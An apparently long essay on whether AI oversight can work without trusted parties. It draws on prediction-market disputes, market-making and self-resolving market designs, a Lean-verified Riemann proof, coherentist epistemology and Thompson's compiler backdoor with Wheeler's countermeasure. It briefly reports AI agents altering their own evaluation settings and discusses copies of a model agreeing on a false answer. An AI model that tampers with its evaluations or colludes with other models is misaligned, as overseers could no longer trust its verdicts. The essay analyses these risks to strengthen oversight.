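The ruling would be defensible if traders had known the rule in advance, since a market can't wait indefinitely for companies to disclose things. But two traders have sued Polymarket, arguing that it changed the question after the event. ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules* reports that they also claim Polymarket controlled much of an outcome it attributes to UMA, because it wrote the rules, posted the clarification and accepted the result. These are allegations, but the voters were choosing between two readings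 of a sentence that Polymarket wrote, and Polymarket had told them which reading it preferred.

### A permanent peace

The second dispute involved much more money. By 15 June 2026, traders had bet over $345 million on whether and when the United States and Iran would sign a peace deal, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The contract with a 15 June deadline accounted for $177 million of the eventual total of $479 million.

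The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that a qualifying agreement had to indicate that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise signal a lasting end to them. By the deadline, the two countries also had to sign it or both confirm publicly that they had. Over the weekend before the deadline, they announced a memorandum that declared a permanent end to military operations but gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Donald Trump signed it on 17 June, two days after the deadline, and told reporters that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

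UMA's token holders ruled that a permanent deal had been reached in time. On 17 June, while they were still voting, more than 99% of the voting power had backed "Yes". Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300 on the contract, analysed the vote for Ynetnews and counted 565 voters. The seven largest had 50.3% of the votes, and all voted "Yes". Aganihu also linked at least three wallets that voted "Yes" to bets on "Yes".

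The two countries soon resumed attacking each other, but this doesn't show that the voters were wrong, because under the rules the outcome depended on what the agreement stated, not on whether it would last. The missed signing date is a better objection, although both governments had made statements before the deadline that supporters of "Yes" took as confirmation. Seven wallets can't explain a 99% vote, since nearly everyone else voted the same way. The other voters may have honestly read the memorandum as permanent, or they may have voted "Yes" because they expected everyone else to.

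### Voting for what others will vote for

Suppose a voter gains one token for siding with the majority and loses one for siding with the minority. The voter is sure that "Yes" is false but thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Voting "Yes" earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 tokens on average, and voting "No" loses 0.2. The voter's belief about which answer is true doesn't affect this calculation. When everyone expects the same answer to win, each voter does best by voting for it, whether it is true or false.

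Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, explains that token votes often work anyway because the truth is a Schelling point, an obvious answer people can settle on without consulting each other. The meaning of "permanent" is not obvious in the way that the winner of a football match is.

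A large token holder can create a different obvious answer. Suppose a simple majority decides, and someone with 40% of the votes publicly backs a false answer. The true answer then needs more than 50 of the remaining 60 percentage points to win. Anyone who expects a sixth of the other votes to follow the large holder has reason to do the same. UMA keeps votes secret until everyone has voted, so people can't copy a running tally, but token holders debate disputes on Discord beforehand.

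*SoK* found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes in 2025. According to Crypto Valley Journal, one actor used 25% of the voting power in March of that year to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way. The Wall Street Journal found that in nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had a financial stake in the bet. A penalty in tokens does little to deter such voters, since someone with $1 million at stake on a false answer would gladly forfeit $50,000 in tokens to get it.

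The foundation that oversees UMA told the newspaper that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. One voter who regularly bet on the disputes he voted on defended the practice, arguing that people with nothing at stake spend at most five minutes on research, while traders have a reason to get it right. He has a point about effort, but a trader has an incentive to vote for the outcome he bet on, even if it's wrong. A rater who is paid the same amount for every label may be careless, but doesn't profit from a particular answer.

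### When the outcome is only a later opinion

Many questions never have an observable outcome. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed using a person's final opinion instead. One model predicts what the person will think at the end of the process, and a second model looks for an argument that would move the person as far as possible from that prediction.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and the first model predicts that the person will end up 50% confident. The second model points to good test results, which raises the person's confidence to 80%. If the first model learns to predict 80% from the start, the second does better by exposing a flaw in the tests, which lowers the person's confidence to 30%. Training is meant to continue until the first model's prediction already accounts for every argument the second could make.

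*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and presents it as an alternative to contests of persuasion. In Hubinger's version, however, a person who has read persuasive arguments still decides the outcome. If a false argument convinces that person and no rebuttal changes their mind, the best prediction is the false answer. The developer has to trust the person's final judgement about as much as in debate.

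Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, remove the final judge as well. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability. The last few participants receive a fixed fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much closer they brought the forecast to the final one:

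payment = r × ln(new / old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old))

Here r is the final forecast, "new" is the participant's forecast and "old" is the one before it. Someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market closes at 80%, and loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so participants can't profit by all giving the same uninformative number.

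Participants may try to mislead whoever makes the final forecast. To discourage this, the last several participants receive the fixed fee, so anyone paid for accuracy has several others reporting after them. Each of these later participants adds private information, which gradually reduces the effect of an earlier lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium.

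Their theorem assumes that participants are perfectly rational, share a prior and each have at least a minimum amount of information. It also assumes that their private information is independent given the true answer. Suppose each participant gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time. By the theorem's formula, roughly the last 45 participants must receive the fixed fee to guarantee that an earlier participant's best guess of the final forecast is within one percentage point of their own honest belief. If the market has a 1% chance of closing after each forecast, each participant has a 64% chance of being paid for accuracy. Participants don't know in advance whether they will be, so they all have some reason to be honest.

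Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to defend for language models. If 45 models learned the same myth from the same web pages, they don't have 45 independent clues, and the final forecast will reflect the myth. The theorem also shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, not that it is the only one. If the market starts at 50% and everyone swaps "yes" and "no", the payments stay the same, as they do in peer prediction.

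There is little practical evidence that markets work without an outcome to settle the bets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the bets at the final prices. But the traders had expected the replication results to settle their bets, so the result doesn't show how they would have traded if they had known that only the price mattered.

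### What a proof checker replaces

A mathematical proof can be checked without waiting for an event or holding a vote. In Lean, a person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof as computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. For example, a proof that every multiple of 4 is even might rewrite 4k as 2 × (2k), and the kernel accepts that step only if it follows from the definitions. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a deceptive model wrote the step, or on how convincing the explanation is.

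Machine-checked proof is the strongest case for the view that trust can shrink. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too much for any human to check, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct, so nobody had to trust Claude, Alpöge or a referee's patience.

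### Checking that it proves the right thing

A proof checker can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Mathematicians have long known, for example, that the zeta function is never zero at numbers whose real part is greater than 1. If someone accidentally wrote a version of the Riemann hypothesis that covered only those numbers, Lean would accept an easy proof of it, and the real problem would remain open.

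The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they ruled this out. Alpöge had used Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined. It states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a "trivial" zero (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described this work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit the proof.

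The communities then put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. But a matching statement could still be misleading if someone had altered the definitions it used, such as that of the zeta function. So Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared all 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical.

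Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explained why the five main theorems match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to related functions. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A badly worded theorem would probably have failed this consistency test.

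This still relies on human judgement, but people had to judge one short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines. The definitions are public, other mathematicians use them, and an expert who finds a mistake can point to the exact line.

### What else stays trusted

Besides the statement, anyone who accepts the proof relies on the kernel, the axioms and the computers that ran the check:

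| Trusted part | How it could fail | Checks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A bug lets a false step through | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |
| Axioms | The proof uses a hidden assumption, or the axioms contradict each other | The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| Computers and files | A machine makes an error, or malicious code interferes with the check | Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof |

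The three axioms are that logically equivalent statements count as equal, that we can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that we can treat related objects as equal when we group them together. Mathematicians routinely accept all three. Trusting a person to read the whole proof without missing anything would be a much stronger assumption.

Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times notes, but none of these checks found an error in the proof. One checker reached a computing limit on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Hindustan Times argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. However, students in Knight and Leveson's experiment independently made some of the same mistakes, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on that argument. Better evidence is that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable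 to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes these checkers and explains that the final checks used an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

This precaution matters for AI oversight generally, because AI agents altered the settings of their own evaluations in 2026, and a verdict is unreliable if the system being judged can change it. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose model found the proof. That would be worrying if the tool's output were the only evidence, but Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could rerun them.

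Institutions may still want a human verdict. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof is correct regardless, but acceptance also involves people understanding the new ideas, which Lean's kernel doesn't help with.

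The greater limitation is that proof checkers work only on questions that people can state formally. A developer can ask for a proof that a program sorts every list correctly, but not for a proof that a reply is kind or a research plan is wise. Even for software, a proof covers only what the specification includes. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that a security firm formally verified the code of Polymarket's new system. Such a proof could guarantee that the system pays the traders the verdict favours, but it could not establish whether a memorandum with 60 days of negotiations still to come counts as a permanent peace.

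## Whether a chain of checks can end without a trusted party

Every form of oversight eventually raises the question of who or what checks the checker, whether that checker is a person or a second model. Even the most thoroughly verified of the programs that checked the Riemann hypothesis proof depend on the soundness of standard set theory, which mathematicians accept without further proof.

### Where the chain can stop

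Philosophers call this the regress of justification, and sceptics in ancient Greece already used it to argue that we should suspend judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Lucy, who believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam. Her reasons are that she has prepared well and did well in the past. But she needs reasons to believe those things too, and then reasons for those reasons. The chain can go three ways:

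- It never ends. Every judge has another judge, which no developer could arrange in practice.
- It runs in a circle. One model grades a second, which grades the first, and two faulty models can approve each other.
- It stops at something unchecked, such as a rater's verdict or an axiom.

Foundationalists accept that a chain of checks must stop at something unchecked, and they try to find good places to stop. Ordinary human labelling works this way, since the checking ends with the rater's label.

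### The coherentist answer

In 1985 the philosopher Laurence BonJour argued that the regress rests on the mistaken assumption that justification runs in a line from one belief to the next. On BonJour's view, we justify a whole system of beliefs by its coherence, meaning that it has no contradictions, many strong connections between its parts and few unexplained anomalies. A single belief is justified because it belongs to such a system, so no belief has to come first and the regress never starts.

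A crossword, an analogy used by the philosopher Susan Haack, illustrates this idea. Each answer supports the ones that cross it, and a finished grid in which everything fits is good evidence that the answers are right. But if we ignored the clues, we could fill the grid with interlocking words that had nothing to do with the puzzle. This illustrates the isolation objection, that a system can be coherent and have no connection with the world. We could also fill the same grid in many different ways, which illustrates the alternative systems objection, that if coherence were enough, many incompatible systems would each be justified.

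Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour gave this role to "cognitively spontaneous beliefs", which we find ourselves having without inferring them from anything else. The pretrained prior has a similar role in internal coherence maximization, because it connects the labels to something other than each other. Philosophers still disagree about whether these beliefs need some credibility of their own or whether their agreement is enough.

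### What matching witnesses establish

We can settle part of this dispute with arithmetic. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose each witness knows who did it half the time and otherwise names one of the ten at random. A witness then names Smith 55% of the time if Smith is guilty (50% from knowledge and 5% by luck) and 5% of the time if Smith is innocent. Each independent report against Smith therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 11. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 11 to 9 after one report, and reach 121 to 9 after two.

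| Reports naming Smith | Probability that Smith is guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 55% |
| Two, independent | 93% |
| Three, independent | 99% |
| Two, but the second witness copies the first half the time | 64% |
| Two, but the second witness always copies the first | 55% |
| Two, but neither witness knows anything | 10% |

The reports are the same in every row with two witnesses. The witnesses came to agree in different ways, but a reader can't tell how from the reports alone. Copying has the same effect as the shared errors that researchers have measured between language models.

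Philosophers have disagreed about the last row. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it very probable, but only if each has at least a little initial credibility. He pointed out that a novel can be completely coherent without giving us any reason to believe it. BonJour replied that the witnesses only needed to be independent, and that enough agreement could show that even habitual liars were telling the truth.

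Lewis was right, at least on the standard way of putting the question in terms of probability. Michael Huemer published a proof in 1997, and Erik Olsson, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, later published a more general one. They assume two things:

- Neither report changes the probability of guilt by itself.
- The reports are independent once we fix whether Smith is guilty, so one witness doesn't influence the other.

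The first assumption means that each report is just as likely whether Smith is guilty or innocent, so it multiplies the odds by 1. We can multiply these factors together under the second assumption, and the product is 1 however many reports there are. Twenty such witnesses would leave the probability that Smith is guilty at 10%.

This seems wrong because twenty witnesses with ten names to choose from would be unlikely to all pick the same one by chance. Roche traces the intuition to our tendency to imagine witnesses who are equally likely to be liars or truth-tellers. Such a witness is right half the time, far more often than the 10% expected from guessing, so one report raises the probability that it was Smith to 50%, and two raise it to 90%. Because a truth-teller can name only one person and a liar can name any of nine, a report carries no information only if the witness is nine times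 as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

BonJour's point about liars is therefore partly right. If each witness lies 80% of the time and picks an innocent person at random, five independent reports against Smith raise the probability of guilt to about 86%. But these liars are right twice as often as chance, so they have some credibility in Lewis's sense. They also haven't agreed on whom to blame. If liars can choose the same innocent person in advance, as copies of one model might, their agreement may be almost no evidence of guilt.

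Roche uses this to defend coherentism. He argues that the fair test is whether coherence helps when we don't know how reliable our sources are, not when we already think they are much more likely to be unreliable than reliable. He suggests treating that ignorance as an even chance that they are reliable or unreliable, in which case agreement does help, but the even chance is an assumption. Olsson and Shogenji conclude in *Can we trust our memories?* that a strong link between coherence and probability depends on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to prefer one. A developer who doesn't know whether a model is deceptive may have no good reason to put the chance at exactly 50%.

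### More coherence and less truth

Even if every witness has some credibility, a more coherent set of reports need not be more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a theorem to this effect in 2003, and Olsson proved another in 2005. A variation on the crime shows how it can happen. Two independent witnesses both name Smith, but we change the number of suspects and how often the witnesses know the culprit:

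| Each witness knows the culprit | Guilt with two suspects | Guilt with ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 90% | 93% |
| One time in ten | 60% | 33% |

Agreement on one name out of ten is more striking than agreement on one out of two, and one well-known measure of coherence scores the first 10 and the second 2. This ranking matches the order of the probabilities in the top row but reverses it in the bottom row. A measure with the opposite ranking would fail in the top row. A measure that scored both cases the same would avoid the problem but would not distinguish between them.

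Olsson's theorem generalises this to cases where two independent witnesses, each with some credibility, report the same thing. For any coherence measure whose score varies with the probabilities in such a case, there is a level of reliability at which the more coherent reports are less likely to be true. Changing the number of suspects also changed how likely Smith was to be guilty before anyone spoke, which could make the comparison unfair. Bovens and Hartmann's proof avoids this objection by also holding fixed the starting probability of what the witnesses report. They found two sets of three statements where the witnesses' reliability determines which set is more probable, so no measure based only on the statements can always rank them correctly.

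So a developer comparing two sets of labels can't decide which to believe from the coherence scores alone. The answer can depend on how reliable the model is, which the developer hoped not to need to know.

The theorems rule out a guarantee, but coherence could still be a useful guide most of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one. This is a reasonable defence of coherence as a rule of thumb, but it is less reassuring when someone searches for the most coherent answers, because the search may find the exceptions.

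Other replies reject the assumptions. Huemer first presented his proof as a refutation of coherentism, but in *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007) he derives a condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can still support each other. His later definition of independence requires that, once one witness has named Smith, the other is more likely to name him if he is guilty than if he is innocent. This rescues coherentism, but it builds in a connection between the testimony and the truth.

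*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2014) shows that the results don't apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details. If two witnesses both mention, without being asked, that the culprit dropped a green umbrella, it's natural to think they saw the same event. But they could also have rehearsed the story, so we still need some reason to think they didn't.

The most persuasive reply is about what the proof means. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) describes noticing a strange shadow one night in his toddler son's room. His son later said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter said it too, apparently while playing. None of these events meant much to Poston separately, but together they prompted a search, which turned up a snake. Poston argues that the proof requires only that, if the reports' agreement is evidence, each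 report is relevant too. It doesn't require us to find each report convincing before we notice that they fit together.

This seems right, and it's useful to developers who combine many weak signals about a model, because they don't need to establish in advance how much each signal is worth. But a real snake prompted the reports, and without some such connection their agreement would have been a coincidence.

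### The same limit in machine learning

Machine learning has its own version of the alternative systems objection. Researchers have long hoped that a program could learn from unlabelled images what varies between them, such as the size and colour of an object. They call the program's representation of the images disentangled if it keeps these factors separate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such a representation without labels is impossible in general without assumptions about both the method and the data.

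Suppose the images show a disc whose size and brightness vary independently, each following the same bell curve. Their sum and difference, once rescaled, also vary independently and follow that bell curve. We could describe every image by either pair of quantities, and both descriptions would predict the same collection of images. A program given only the images can't determine which description we would consider natural.

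The theorem shows that there are infinitely many such alternatives whenever there is more than one independent factor. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the result holds even with infinitely many images, because the competing descriptions agree on all of them.

A method can still succeed in practice if it happens to be biased toward the right kind of description for the data. To test how reliably this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. The researchers found no label-free score that reliably identified the good models.

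They also tried using labels from one dataset to choose the method and settings for another. The chosen model matched or beat a randomly selected one 59.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the labels came from the same dataset. These models are old, and later methods may have more suitable biases. But the developer would still be relying on those biases, much as an unlabelled search of a model's activations relies on salience.

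### A compiler that hides its own tampering

So far, the arguments favour the view that trust can't disappear. They don't show that it can't shrink, and the best example of how it can comes from computer security. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, which the computer runs. In Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to tamper with a compiler so that nobody could find the tampering in any source code:

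1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. Compile this source code and install the resulting executable as the official compiler.
4. Remove both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but compilers usually compile themselves. When someone uses the tampered executable to compile the clean source code, the executable puts both changes back. An expert could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

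According to Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson also used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. Developers face a similar problem when one model labels or writes the training data for the next. They can inspect the next model's code and training instructions, but a flaw may have come from the earlier model.

### Checking one compiler with another

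David Wheeler's dissertation develops a test for this attack, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. It needs the compiler's source code and a second compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the test works like this:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler.
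2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

The executable from step 1 will usually look nothing like the suspect one, because different compilers translate code differently. But it should behave the same way, since both follow the same source code. Compilers that behave the same way produce the same output from the same input, so the executable from step 2 should match the suspect one exactly. If the suspect compiler contains hidden changes, the two will differ unless the second compiler introduced exactly the same changes.

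| Suspect compiler | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Match |
| Tampered with | Clean | Mismatch |
| Clean | Tampered with in a way that affects the test | Mismatch |
| Tampered with | Tampered with to the same effect | Match, so the attack goes unnoticed |

Wheeler proved that the test works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large, widely used compiler. Another of the four was a small compiler that researchers had deliberately corrupted, and the test detected the corruption.

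We still have to trust several things. The second compiler must not contain the same attack, and it must interpret the programming language as the source code requires. The suspect compiler must always give the same output for the same input. The computers and the program that compares the files must not interfere with the result. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source code of every version for malicious instructions. An attacker could add them to one version and remove them from the next.

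This still requires much less trust than relying on the original compiler. The second compiler can be slow, buggy or even malicious, as long as these flaws don't affect the test. An attacker would have to tamper with both compilers to the same effect, usually without knowing which second compiler the defender will choose. The defender could write a simple compiler in secret, or repeat the test with several compilers so that the attacker would have to corrupt all of them.

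Wheeler also considers why we shouldn't use the second compiler for everything. We would then have to protect it perfectly, because an attacker who corrupted it could corrupt everything it compiled, so we would only have moved our trust to the second compiler. Using both compilers reduces the trust we need because they check each other.

This is harder to do with language models. The test relies on an exact standard, since two correct compilers built from the same source code must produce identical files. Two honest models can give different but reasonable answers about whether a research plan is safe, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with either. A match also proves less. Wheeler acknowledges Knight and Leveson's finding that independent programmers make some of the same mistakes, but points out that two people are very unlikely to write the same self-copying attack by accident.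 Language models, however, can easily pick up the same misconception without anyone planting it.

### Three different claims

The claim that oversight could do without trust may mean any of three things. The most ambitious version is that a scheme could work with no assumptions. The witness proof and the disentanglement theorem count strongly against this. In each, the available evidence fits incompatible accounts equally well, and only an outside assumption can favour one of them. Neither result covers every scheme, but the regress gives a more general reason for doubt, because any explanation of why a scheme's verdicts are reliable will contain premises, just as even Lean needs axioms.

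The more modest claim that no single party has to be trusted can hold for at least some parts of a scheme. When three independent witnesses name Smith, the probability of guilt is 99%. If we then learn that one of them knew nothing, it falls only to 93%. In Wheeler's test, corrupting either compiler alone produces a mismatch, so neither has to be trusted on its own. If different people repeat the test on different machines, no single computer has to be trusted either.

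But the checks all depend on something in common, which is easy to overlook. The witness calculation assumes that the culprit is one of the ten suspects, and adding witnesses who choose from that list can't reveal that it left someone out. Whoever drew up the list is a single trusted party, as is whoever writes a rule that every debater has to accept. For language models, the shared element could be the training data or the wording of the question, and adding more models would help with neither.

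The last claim is that no human has to be trusted. None of these arguments shows that a chain of checks must end with a person. The calculation would be the same if the witnesses were cameras, and a computer can carry out Wheeler's comparison without help. When the question is what people want, the evidence has to come from them at some point, as the poems about the sun showed, but they don't have to judge every output.

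Even without human referees, oversight needs several independent checks. If one model wrote the tests, graded the answers and reviewed its own source code, a single hidden flaw in that model could corrupt every verdict. A developer would be safer with three fallible but independent raters.
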